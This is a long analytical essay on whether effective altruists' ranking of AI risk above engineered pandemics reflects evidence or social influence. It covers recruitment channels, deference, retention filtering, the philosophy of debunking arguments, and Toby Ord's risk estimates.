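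No biotechnology company has played such a part in effective altruism, so biosecurity lacks the constant contact with an industry that AI safety has. Working with established biosecurity centres and non-profits can make a pandemic seem more urgent and provide early information, but unlike AI companies, these organisations have no shares that could make their employees billionaires.

The difference arises partly because AI companies build the systems that effective altruists fear, so people who want to make those systems safer have good reason to work inside the companies. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way in 2017. No industry makes engineered pandemics. The closest equivalents are firms that manufacture DNA to order, because they can refuse to make dangerous sequences. Someone applying the same reasoning to biosecurity might have tried to join those firms' boards, but the firms control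 only one of several routes to a biological attack.

Some of the contact between effective altruists and the life sciences now comes through AI companies. Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving, now leads work on life sciences and curing diseases at the OpenAI Foundation, according to Granted AI, a website about research funding. His early priorities include Alzheimer's disease and public health data, but not pandemic prevention. AI companies also try to stop people from using their models to make biological weapons, so effective altruists who work at them may hear about engineered pandemics more often than most people.

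## Recruitment, deference and who stays

Most effective altruists have never worked at an AI company or lived with someone who did. They learned which problems to care about from websites, reading groups, conferences and other members. Some accepted the arguments for putting AI first, others may have adopted that ranking from people they trusted, and people who disagreed may have gradually left. Each process produces committed members who favour AI, but how much their agreement counts as evidence depends on which process produced it.

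### How newcomers learn the ranking

Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and four colleagues studied how these ideas spread. Their ethnography, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), treats effective altruists, longtermists and AI safety researchers as overlapping groups that have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It analyses four channels that sustain this community: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

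The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on forums and takes a job building language models. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed named *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's books and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* as the books that recruits had in common. She also described 80,000 Hours' job board, which directs people worried about AI to employers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government.

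Forecasting turns an argument into a number, such as the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and people can adopt the number without following the argument. An employee of 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, described doing this cautiously. The employee found the arguments of people with high estimates persuasive but distrusted the social setting they came from, and so "deferred at a discount" and settled near 5%. The employee acknowledged that discounting rewards specialists for giving more extreme figures. Another forum user doubted that anyone exaggerated for this reason but suspected that 5% often just meant "can't rule it out".

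The research channel also relies on trust. Ahmed told Overthink that people post work on forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts because the subject feels urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. Prizes attract work to the questions their organisers consider important.

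*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the ethnography as a warning about close-knit networks, heavy reliance on reputation and a possible "monoculture". It proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. But showing how a belief spreads does not show that it is mistaken. Ahmed found most of her interviewees very earnest, and many seemed to want a place where they could discuss AI risk without stigma. She and her colleagues did not compare AI with biosecurity.

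Their four channels suggest a difference between AI and biosecurity, because all four depend on public writing and biosecurity specialists publish less. A newcomer who spends a year on the forums will probably read much more about AI, even if the two dangers are equally serious.

Funders have strengthened these channels for AI in particular. A member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team aims to bring talented people into work on all global catastrophic risks, but now focuses mostly on AI. It has funded 80,000 Hours, university groups, the research training programme MATS and the course provider BlueDot Impact. Conversations with people now working on AI risk suggest to the team that earlier recruitment had "large and predictable effects" on them. The team has an interest in believing that its grants worked,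 but if it is right, similar spending on biosecurity recruitment would probably have produced more biosecurity specialists, and part of the difference in numbers between the two fields reflects what funders chose to promote.

People who join this way may not know why they agree. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written for people who run such programmes, warns that members of a reading group may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may notice their confusion and believe the conclusions anyway. The post also considers whether this matters, since people might do useful work on AI safety without their own view of why it is important.

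### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours, the movement's main source of career advice, announced in March 2025 that it would narrow its focus to helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was limited time to act before laws and norms were in place.

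80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so its ranking of causes did not change. But it said it would now do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI, and acknowledged that this would make those areas more neglected. It would keep its old articles online, possibly less prominently, and set a higher bar for listing jobs outside AI. It suggested that someone else might start a careers advice organisation for biosecurity or nuclear security.

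It still planned to cover how AI could increase biological risks, and had recently updated its advice on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. But someone whose interest in pandemics has nothing to do with AI would now find less new material. Before 2025, such a person could learn about both AI and biosecurity in the same place.

One forum user objected that newer and smaller projects could not quickly replace 80,000 Hours, a career adviser with thirteen years of experience and trust. The user wrote that if AGI was five years away, the world needed biosecurity experts preparing for pandemics whether or not they saw their work as related to AI. The user would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. A staff member answered that 80,000 Hours had considered a second website and might still build one, but that its existing site did not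 convey how urgent it thought AI was. The staff member also thought the old articles on pandemics would remain useful to people sceptical about AI. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described young newcomer thought the change might be justified but was wary of the lack of transparency and consultation.

In a forum essay, another member called the new strategy the clearest example of people giving up comparing causes because they believed they already had the answer. The essay opens with a retreat held by a former EA group, where nearly every session concerned AI research or policy and biosecurity received only "some lip service". The writer labels the anecdote as fictionalised, so it records only an impression. More tellingly, the writer reports meeting impressive graduates of an introductory AI course who did not seem to know that anyone worried about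 existential risk. Nobody asked people recruited this way to compare AI with pandemics, so they have not ranked AI above pandemics.

Koehler, replying partly on behalf of 80,000 Hours, agreed that some signs were worrying and wanted more research comparing causes. But Koehler had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether their field's prevailing approach was best for the world.

The 2025 change cannot explain the 2024 survey ratings or the funding gap that already existed that year. It also doesn't show whether social influence was at work, because an organisation following the evidence would also narrow its focus if it came to believe that powerful AI was near. Whatever its reasons, the change makes it easier for newcomers to adopt the existing ranking, because fewer of them will encounter an up-to-date case for anything else.

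### What highly engaged members believe

The 2024 EA Survey provides the best evidence on how commitment to the movement relates to cause preferences. Respondents rated their engagement with EA ideas and the community on a five-point scale, and the analysts counted the top two answers as high engagement and the rest as low. They used regressions to predict the rating of each cause from engagement, age, years in the movement, student status, race (white or not) and gender (man or not).

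High engagement was the strongest predictor of cause ratings. Highly engaged respondents rated AI, animal welfare and building the EA movement higher than less engaged respondents did, and rated global poverty and climate change lower. Both groups rated biosecurity similarly. The models also controlled for years in the movement, so committed members having joined earlier does not fully explain the link between engagement and AI.

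Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad groups of causes:

| Group of causes | Highly engaged members | Less engaged members |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist, including global catastrophic risks | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term and focused on humans | 29.6% | 45.8% |

The longtermist category includes pandemics as well as AI, so these figures don't show how either group would divide money between the two. The ratings of individual causes are more useful. Longtermism, tolerance of risk and reluctance to defer to mainstream experts were all associated with higher ratings of AI, but had little bearing on ratings of biosecurity.

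Committed members might favour AI because of socialisation. They spend more time with people who favour it, hear doubts less often, and may find that sharing the preference helps them belong or get a job. They might equally have been persuaded by argument, since they have read more and had more chances to raise objections. Gleiberman, who describes a recruitment funnel, takes the first view, but the link between engagement and favouring AI is compatible with both.

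If engagement mainly taught people to care about existential risks in general, it should have raised ratings of biosecurity as well as AI. Whatever engaged members learn, or already believe when they become engaged, must therefore favour AI in particular. Defenders can argue that the danger from pandemics needs little explanation, especially after COVID-19, while the danger from AI takes longer to understand. Critics can argue that support for pandemic prevention is too common to mark anyone as a committed member. The survey's questions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

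Engaged members also rate animal welfare more highly than less engaged members do, although no animal charity can offer the salaries or prestige of an AI company. This complicates the critics' case, because it suggests that money alone is a poor explanation for what engaged members believe. Socialisation could still explain both results, because effective altruists who spend time together at conferences and retreats may adopt one another's views on meat as well as on AI. Persuasion could also explain them, since the arguments for both causes are unusual and newcomers may not have heard them.

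The answers about experts are also ambiguous, because people who reject deference to mainstream experts may form their own opinions or may defer to other effective altruists. The survey did not measure deference to other effective altruists. On average, though, respondents somewhat agreed that they had learned a lot from members who favoured different causes, which counts against the idea that the community hears only one side.

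### A filter that changes nobody's mind

Committed members could be more focused on AI than newcomers, without any persuasion or social pressure, if people who put AI first are more likely to stay. Suppose that 1,000 people join, half of them put AI first, and nobody changes their mind. Several years later, 200 of the 500 who put AI first are still in the movement (40%), but only 50 of the other 500 are (10%). Of the 250 people who remain, 80% put AI first.

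The result depends on the ratio of the two retention rates. The newcomers were evenly split, and AI supporters were four times as likely to stay, so the veterans favour AI by four to one. The yearly difference in retention could be much smaller. If 80% of AI supporters and 64% of the others stayed each year, about 131 AI supporters and 34 others would remain after six years, and 79% of the veterans would put AI first.

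Filtering can also reproduce the survey's result for biosecurity. Suppose every newcomer in the example rates biosecurity near the top, whichever cause they put first. Those who leave then rate biosecurity the same as those who stay, so filtering raises veterans' average rating of AI without changing their average rating of biosecurity. Engagement is not the same as length of membership, but the same arithmetic applies if AI supporters are more likely than others to become highly engaged.

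These numbers are invented, but AI supporters do have more reasons to stay in the movement because they can find more jobs, grants and colleagues there. One forum user wrote that talented people who don't work on AI were less and less likely to join, partly because funding for other projects had dried up. The user thought these people were the best placed to help the movement correct its mistakes. No survey appears to have measured how often people with different priorities leave.

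Filtering probably doesn't fully explain the shift toward AI, since many respondents to the 2019 survey said they had changed their preferred cause after joining. But they were recalling their earlier views, and the survey missed people who had left.

Filtering can also change people's minds if newcomers defer to those who stayed. A newcomer who meets 250 veterans and finds that 200 of them favour AI may infer that most people favour it once they have thought about it, and so adopt that view. In the example, the inference would be wrong, because the original 1,000 newcomers were evenly split and the veterans' agreement reflects only which of them stayed.

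### The arguments people never develop

A community can also filter arguments. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, was uneasy about very high estimates of the danger, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He argued that a small group of intelligent people had spent years developing arguments that AI was dangerous, while no community had put as much effort into looking for arguments that it was not.

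Sempere quoted members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compared the debate over AI risk with Christian apologetics, the defence of Christian doctrine by argument. People who find the doctrine plausible may spend their careers defending it, while most who find it absurd do something else. A fair-minded visitor will then find that the believers have an answer to every common objection. Similarly, a neuroscientist who thinks AI risk is nonsense is unlikely to spend years refuting it. The sceptic's quick objections may have good answers, but nobody learns how strong the sceptical case would be after years of work.

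The argument implies that winning debates is weaker evidence than it seems when one side has had far more time to prepare, but it does not show that the believers are wrong. One of the forecasters pointed out that defenders of evolution had also assembled ready answers to creationists.

Sempere suspected that pressure also affected which arguments people accepted. He noted that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and argued that isolating people from their normal surroundings can make many beliefs, including false ones, more attractive. He had seen some of this at a rationality camp for young people. He also quoted a co-founder who had left the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clearer thinking. The co-founder alleged that CFAR usually concealed one of its aims, which was to make participants afraid of AI and possibly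 recruit them to projects like MIRI's.

A forum user who had attended two CFAR workshops replied that neither had seemed dishonest and that stories about the organisation conflicted. The user also thought the comparison with apologists was unfair because effective altruists search harder for flaws in their own arguments. They added that the field was fairly old by then, and that the thousandth argument for a position is much less likely to change the balance than the tenth. They also argued that social pressure outside the movement encouraged people to dismiss AI risk as science fiction. Another commenter objected that MIRI existed to promote concern about AI, while no comparable organisation argued against it.

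The reply about the field's age is reasonable but incomplete. Who had a reason to look for arguments matters more than how many arguments there are, and several likely sceptics would not talk to Open Philanthropy.

This kind of selection also affects biosecurity, since people who doubt that pandemics could end civilisation rarely make a career of saying so. But biosecurity has an established profession whose members can challenge exaggerated claims. Sempere's doubts made him somewhat more favourable to measures that protect against many dangers at once, such as bunkers. Yet after all his deductions, including those for selection, he still put the chance of doom from AI at around 10%.

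### Deference to Yudkowsky

Newcomers who cannot assess the arguments have good reason to consult someone who has studied them for years. For AI risk, that person has often been Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" suggested that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In June of that year, *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) responded that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other intelligent people who had spent a long time on the subject.

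Garfinkel supported this with a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions. At about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers having a crucial insight and building such a system in a basement, without much computing power. Later progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and acknowledged that a full record would look better.

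Garfinkel wrote that excessive confidence about AI could lead people to neglect other risks. He was especially concerned about newcomers and about "deference cascades", in which people adopt a view from others who had themselves adopted it from someone else. Suppose one person studies the arguments and estimates a 50% chance of disaster, and four friends adopt the figure out of trust. A sixth person who hears it from all five may wrongly think that all five studied the arguments.

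In later comments, Garfinkel connected the problem to biosecurity, predicting that people choosing between careers in AI policy and biological policy would say that a good estimate of AI risk mattered a great deal to them. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone within a few years has much less reason to prepare for a pandemic than someone who puts the chance at 5%.

He inferred that deference was common from the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity", an essay that contained no substantial new arguments. This is suggestive, but readers may also have reacted to its bleak message or used the occasion to discuss arguments they already knew.

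An AI safety researcher objected that a mixed record comes with being a pioneer, since people who make no bold claims can't be caught making false ones. The researcher thought the main reason to defer to someone is to learn which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky had been exceptionally good at identifying them. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an innovative thinker but considered the accuracy of his probabilities a separate question. Garfinkel also conceded that his own post had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's experience against his mistakes.

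The critic cited the movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as strong evidence in his favour. It would be if members had moved because they examined his arguments or saw his predictions come true, but the reasoning is circular if they moved because they trusted him. People who resisted at first provide better evidence, and Garfinkel gave the example of Holden Karnofsky, whose change of mind showed some openness to correction.

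Garfinkel thought that AI with the wrong goals might deserve more attention than any other existential risk, and he did not want to reverse the ranking. If people deferred less to Yudkowsky, many would therefore be less certain of disaster, but they would not necessarily put biosecurity first.

Experienced members can also defer to a general mood rather than to one person. A longtermist noticed in an EA Forum post that colleagues had become less worried about extinction and more worried that a few people might use AI to seize power. The writer found several good reasons for the change but little published argument for it, and worried about "deferring to the 'general zeitgeist'" without fully understanding it. In the discussion, MacAskill reported a survey of 16 people at a summit on existential security. Asked where to assign a highly capable person, they ranked biological risk fifth of nine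 areas, behind four concerned with AI and its consequences. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased.

### Pressure to agree

*Doing EA Better* (2023), an anonymous critique by about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, argued that groups solve complex problems better when their members have different backgrounds and can challenge one another. It said effective altruists were too similar, too hierarchical and too closed to outside knowledge. Employers and funders asked whether applicants were "value-aligned". In practice, the critique said, this meant accepting a package of beliefs that included longtermism, utilitarianism and rationalist habits of reasoning. It also accused organisations of preferring inexperienced insiders to outside experts.

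The critics also wrote that members welcomed shallow criticism, which suggests technical improvements, but punished deep criticism, which questions basic methods or powerful people. They added that people with serious doubts kept quiet because a few closely connected funders supported most of the work. Their main example was an entry in a competition for criticism of the movement. Its pseudonymous author warned about conflicts of interest, including the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize, and Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed soon afterwards.

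Prominent funders had publicly said they valued moderation and pluralism. The critics believed the funders were sincere, but thought applicants would still judge the risk by who received grants. Anonymity makes the allegations hard to check, though people who feared for their careers would be expected to stay anonymous. Garfinkel, however, criticised one of the most admired figures in AI safety under his own name, and his critics answered him at length, so open disagreement was evidently possible, at least for established members.

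The critique does not fully explain why AI ranks above biosecurity. The beliefs it calls orthodox support work on every existential risk, and an applicant who wanted to prevent engineered pandemics would usually have passed the test of value alignment. The preference for insiders may have harmed biosecurity more than AI safety, because public health officials, virologists and engineers unfamiliar with longtermism have much of the knowledge biosecurity needs, while more of the experts in AI safety were already insiders.

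### Following the same people over time

The EA Survey compares different people in each round, so it cannot separate people who changed their views from people who joined or left. Researchers could do so by asking newcomers to rate the causes, contacting them again every year, and continuing to survey those who leave. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Members who stay | Members who leave |
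|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Their ratings of AI remain steady | They rated AI lower from the start |
| Socialisation | Their ratings move towards those of their friends and colleagues | Their ratings drift back once they lose touch |
| Persuasion | Their ratings change after they study arguments or learn of new evidence | They keep their new views |

Separating socialisation from persuasion would be the hardest part, because friends also supply arguments. Researchers could study students who happen to join a university group whose leaders work on biosecurity. If socialisation explains students' views, these students should come to favour biosecurity even if they read the same material as students elsewhere, whereas if persuasion does, both groups should reach similar conclusions. Researchers could also ask people to state the best objections to their view, since someone who adopted a ranking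 of causes without weighing the arguments should find this harder.

The change at 80,000 Hours offers another test of whether career advice shapes what people believe. The organisation reduced its new material on biosecurity in March 2025, while other routes into the movement continued. If the advice shapes beliefs, people who arrive through 80,000 Hours after that date should rate biosecurity lower than its earlier recruits did, and the drop should be larger than any among people who arrive by other routes. A difference in newcomers' first ratings could still mean that the new material attracts a different audience. A gap that widened as the same people continued to use the site would be better evidence that the advice had changed their views.

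## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if such studies showed that friends and career advice had led most members to put AI first, a defender could answer that this has no bearing on whether AI is the greater danger. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief merely by its origin. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, credits the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel and gives the example of someone who objects to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The objection fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful.

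Yudkowsky argued in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) that people should consider where an idea came from when the evidence for it is not clear-cut. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since established it so firmly that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky advised people to give technical arguments priority and to be wary of explaining away beliefs they dislike. But he also told people who lose trust in a source to doubt every idea they got from it, without automatically adopting the opposite. Someone who learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky and then read Garfinkel's list of his failed predictions could apply that advice to Yudkowsky's estimates.

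Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI or an engineered pandemic is more likely to end civilisation. The evidence is much less conclusive than it is for benzene, so the origin of the ranking matters more.

### What an unreliable source can prove

A magic eight-ball is a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that the toy is right about half the time. Someone who discovers that a belief came from an eight-ball may lose their justification for it, but has learned nothing about whether it is false. They could infer that it is false only if the source were wrong more often than right. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe.

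Critics of effective altruism can't show from the movement's history alone that AI is the smaller danger unless they show that effective altruists are more likely to put AI first when it doesn't deserve priority than when it does. None of the mechanisms critics propose has this effect. A fascination with machine learning, for example, would draw people to AI whether the danger was large or small.

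Klement also describes a kind of argument that a causal explanation of a belief can legitimately defeat. People sometimes infer that a belief is true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it. His students have defended Christianity this way, reasoning that whole communities would not have believed the accounts of Jesus's life unless something like the events described had happened. A sceptic may reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. If the sceptic is right, the argument fails, although Christianity may still be true.

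Effective altruists make a similar inference when, like one of Garfinkel's critics, they treat the number of thoughtful people who came to worry about AI as evidence of the danger. So it is not a fallacy to reply that deference, or the departure of people who disagreed, better explains that number.

### Cohen's worry

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on the facts. Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might hold his view because he had gone to Oxford.

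In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses his case to ask when such a discovery should lower someone's confidence. She calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a person's belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. All beliefs have some irrelevant influences, so if these always undermined a belief, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything. But people can't ignore them all, since someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it.

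Some explanations of a belief also justify it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Karnofsky's conversations with AI researchers may also have both caused and justified his belief, since he learned from them that the experts had no well-developed rebuttal.

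According to Vavova, White thinks irrelevant influences are troubling only because of something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard reject the distinction. Vavova answers that influences can be troubling even when nobody disagrees, as when a dictator has brainwashed everyone. Disagreement and irrelevant influences can both be evidence of error, and she thinks people should respond to the error.

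She illustrates this with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to say that half the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers interpret the data this way. They won't tell you which video you saw. You now have about a 50% chance of having misread the data, so you should become less confident. You can't defend your belief by replying that pet therapy does work and that you must therefore have been lucky, because that assumes the belief in doubt.

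Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it relies on neither the belief nor the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error is not enough to require revision, and people don't have to prove that they are reliable before keeping a belief. White had objected to requiring such proof because it leads to general scepticism.

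Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to study philosophy. Since their students reached opposite conclusions, at least one group was wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. Vavova concludes that he should have lost confidence. She contrasts this with a hypothetical case in which Harvard's leading philosopher was unusually charismatic and Oxford's was boring. If Cohen had known this, he could have kept his belief, because Harvard students would have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly.

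### The same test for effective altruists

An effective altruist can try the same exercise by setting aside the arguments about AI and asking whether a community like this one would be likely to overrate the danger. Many members studied computing, some work for AI companies, and newcomers read far more about AI than about pandemics. People who put other causes first may also have fewer reasons to stay. These factors could tilt the community towards AI in particular, so members have a specific reason to think they might be wrong.

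Other facts are reassuring. Karnofsky resisted the argument for eight years, and highly engaged members also favour animal welfare, which offers no comparable money or prestige. Transhumanist origins also give little reason for doubt. They help explain how the founders came to think about AI, much as Kekulé's dream explains how he came to think of benzene as a ring, but they don't show that later members judged the evidence badly.

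Vavova's test therefore seems to call for some loss of confidence, but how much is unclear because nobody has measured how strongly these influences affect members' judgement. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that people in this position have a reason to investigate further. For effective altruists, this would mean comparing AI and biosecurity afresh, preferably with help from people who have no stake in the answer.

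### Critics, biologists and sceptics have friends too

David Bloor, who studied the sociology of science at the University of Edinburgh, opposed the habit of explaining other people's mistakes by their friends and careers, and one's own correct beliefs by the evidence. His 1976 book set out four requirements for the sociology of knowledge, which are quoted in *SOCI 325*, a university course on the subject. Explanations should look for causes, be impartial between true and false beliefs, and apply to sociology itself. They should also be symmetrical, which means that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs".

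Bloor told Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, that critics had misread his call for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs as a claim that they are equally valid. He also held that evidence can shape a belief that has social causes. A sociologist can accept both that Karnofsky's friends influenced him and that he learned something true from them.

The symmetry principle applies to people who dismissed AI risk. The stigma once attached to AI safety and the fear of losing funding could have led them to dismiss the danger whether or not it was real. These pressures give effective altruists an independent reason, of the kind Vavova allows, to discount experts' earlier silence.

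Biosecurity professionals have social reasons to worry about pandemics. They trained to think about pathogens, and their jobs depend on governments and donors taking outbreaks seriously. If they ranked pandemics above AI, these influences would help explain why. This would differ from Cohen's example because the Oxford and Harvard students knew the same arguments, whereas a virologist may never have studied the arguments for AI risk.

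Critics of effective altruism also want their colleagues' respect, and some work in fields where people distrust fortunes made in technology. A journalist may attract more readers with a story about a hidden agenda than with one about an honest disagreement. No one appears to have studied the critics as Gleiberman studied effective altruists. A symmetrical account would look for social causes of both Dylan Matthews's early criticism and his later change of mind about AI risk, and for evidence that appeared in between.

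If social causes were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit the beliefs of effective altruists, biosecurity professionals, sceptics and critics alike. It matters more whether a group would have reached a different conclusion if the facts had been different.

### How much a group's agreement is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Imagine 200 equally likely worlds, in 100 of which AI is a larger risk than engineered pandemics. Suppose that effective altruists would put AI first with probability 0.9 if it were the larger risk, and 0.6 if it were not. They would then put AI first correctly in 90 worlds and mistakenly in 60. Someone who knows only that they have put AI first should therefore think there is a 90 in 150 chance, or 60%, that they are right.

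The community's agreement raises the probability that AI is the larger risk only from 50% to 60%, because its members would quite often favour AI even if it were not. If they had not put AI first, that would have been much stronger evidence. It would happen in 10 of 100 worlds where AI is the larger risk and 40 of 100 where it is not, so it would lower the probability to 20%.

Suppose another group, with no connection to effective altruism, considers the same question. It would put AI first with probability 0.7 if AI were the larger risk, and 0.2 if it were not. It would agree with the effective altruists in 63 of the 90 worlds where they were right, and in only 12 of the 60 where they were wrong. If it does put AI first, the probability that AI is the larger risk rises to 63 in 75, or 84%. This group would miss a real danger from AI more often than effective altruists would, but its agreement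 is better evidence because it seldom favours AI by mistake.

The result depends on the two groups being independent. This doesn't mean that they must disagree, or that their verdicts are unrelated, since both respond to the same facts. It means that once we know which risk is really larger, one group's verdict tells us nothing more about the other's. If a persuasive but mistaken book misled the effective altruists, the other group must not have relied on it too. Copying weakens the evidence:

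| How the second group reaches its verdict | Probability that AI is the larger risk if both groups put it first |
|---|---|
| Always judges for itself | 84% |
| Has a 50% chance of copying the effective altruists, and otherwise judges for itself | 68% |
| Always copies the effective altruists | 60% |

Similarly, Barnett argues that if anyone could have predicted with certainty that 20 thinkers would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one of them. A survey of thousands of effective altruists therefore doesn't provide thousands of separate pieces of evidence about AI, especially if many of them learned the ranking from the same website.

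However, agreement between people who influence each other can still be evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that it is often a bad idea for a novice simply to count experts, but he argues that additional experts can add something even when they are not independent. If a member checks an argument they heard from Yudkowsky, and would probably have rejected it if it were bad, their agreement is further evidence.

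Much of the dispute over effective altruism can be framed as a disagreement about whether the community would still have put AI first if the danger were small. Defenders think it would have been much less likely to, while critics think it would have done so almost regardless of the danger's size.

### What remains after a successful debunking

If the critics were entirely right, the community would have a 90% chance of putting AI first whichever risk was larger. Its choice would then be no evidence of which risk was larger, and the probability that AI was the larger risk would stay at 50%. That probability would fall below 50% only if the community were more likely to favour AI when AI was the smaller risk.

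People who have studied the arguments themselves need not start from even odds. Suppose someone's own reading leads them to think there is a 75% chance that AI is the larger risk. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, learning that the community agrees would raise this to about 82%. A successful debunking would return it to 75%, provided that the community had not influenced their reading.

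For members, that condition is hard to meet. In Vavova's experiment, the hidden cues changed how strong the data seemed, so participants could not settle the matter by finding the data just as convincing on a second look. Years among people who worry about AI might similarly change how strong the arguments for putting AI first seem. But someone who had seen the other video could still assess the data on pet therapy, and people outside the movement can likewise judge the arguments about AI, even if the community's agreement is no evidence for them. They would have to allow for Sempere's point that nobody has put as much effort into developing the opposing case.

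A successful debunking would not show that biosecurity should rank higher. If effective altruists are poor judges of which dangers matter most, their high opinion of biosecurity is weaker evidence too, since much of it comes from the same people and organisations that prioritise AI. A critic who wants to reverse the ranking needs evidence about pandemics and AI themselves.

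## The reasons given for ranking AI above biosecurity

The best-known direct comparison of AI and pandemics is in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which estimates a 1 in 10 chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century and a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will. If those figures are roughly right, AI is about three times as likely to cause such a catastrophe, regardless of who finds that conclusion attractive. But the figures depend heavily on judgement, and the size of a risk doesn't by itself determine where the next dollar should be spent.

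### How Ord reached his estimates

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said he multiplied two estimates to get his 10% figure for AI. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Humans' intelligence and ability to work together let them decide what happens to orangutans and blackbirds, and a more intelligent machine would take that advantage away.

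Progress in AI is evidence about how likely people are to build a machine more intelligent than humans. Someone who raised that probability to 90% and kept the rest of Ord's calculation would put the risk at 18%, more than five times his figure for engineered pandemics. Evidence about losing control of the machine is much harder to find, because no species has ever built something more intelligent than itself, so Ord's 20% for that step is his own judgement.

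For pandemics, Ord could start from data. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of wiping out the species each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Ord concluded that the risk from all natural causes is below about 1 in 2,000 per century, and he put the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. Modern travel makes outbreaks harder to contain, but medicine and quarantine help, and Ord thought the risk remained in the same range after these changes.

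Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher than his estimate for natural ones because someone may intend to kill everyone. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and they kill their hosts only to the extent that killing helps them spread. A military laboratory or a cult could design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible. Ord attributed little of the risk to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or lethal to study it, because the result is usually only somewhat worse than the wild strain. History supports his low estimate for natural pandemics, but nearly all of the increase is based on judgement.

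Ord warned in the book that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI might then be 1 in 30 and the risk from engineered pandemics 1 in 10, which would reverse their order. His figures give good reason to take both dangers seriously, but they don't justify great confidence about which is larger.

### Survivors and adversaries

History supports MacAskill's point that some people would survive even a terrible pandemic. The Black Death killed 25 to 50% of Europeans, and the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed up to 90% of the people there. A pandemic that killed 99% of humanity today would leave about 80 million survivors. If they could rebuild, the disaster would not be existential.

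This consideration matters most to longtermists. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would see little difference between a pandemic that kills 99% of them and one that kills everybody. That person would also give more weight to pandemics that kill a few hundred million people, which hardly affect Ord's comparison.

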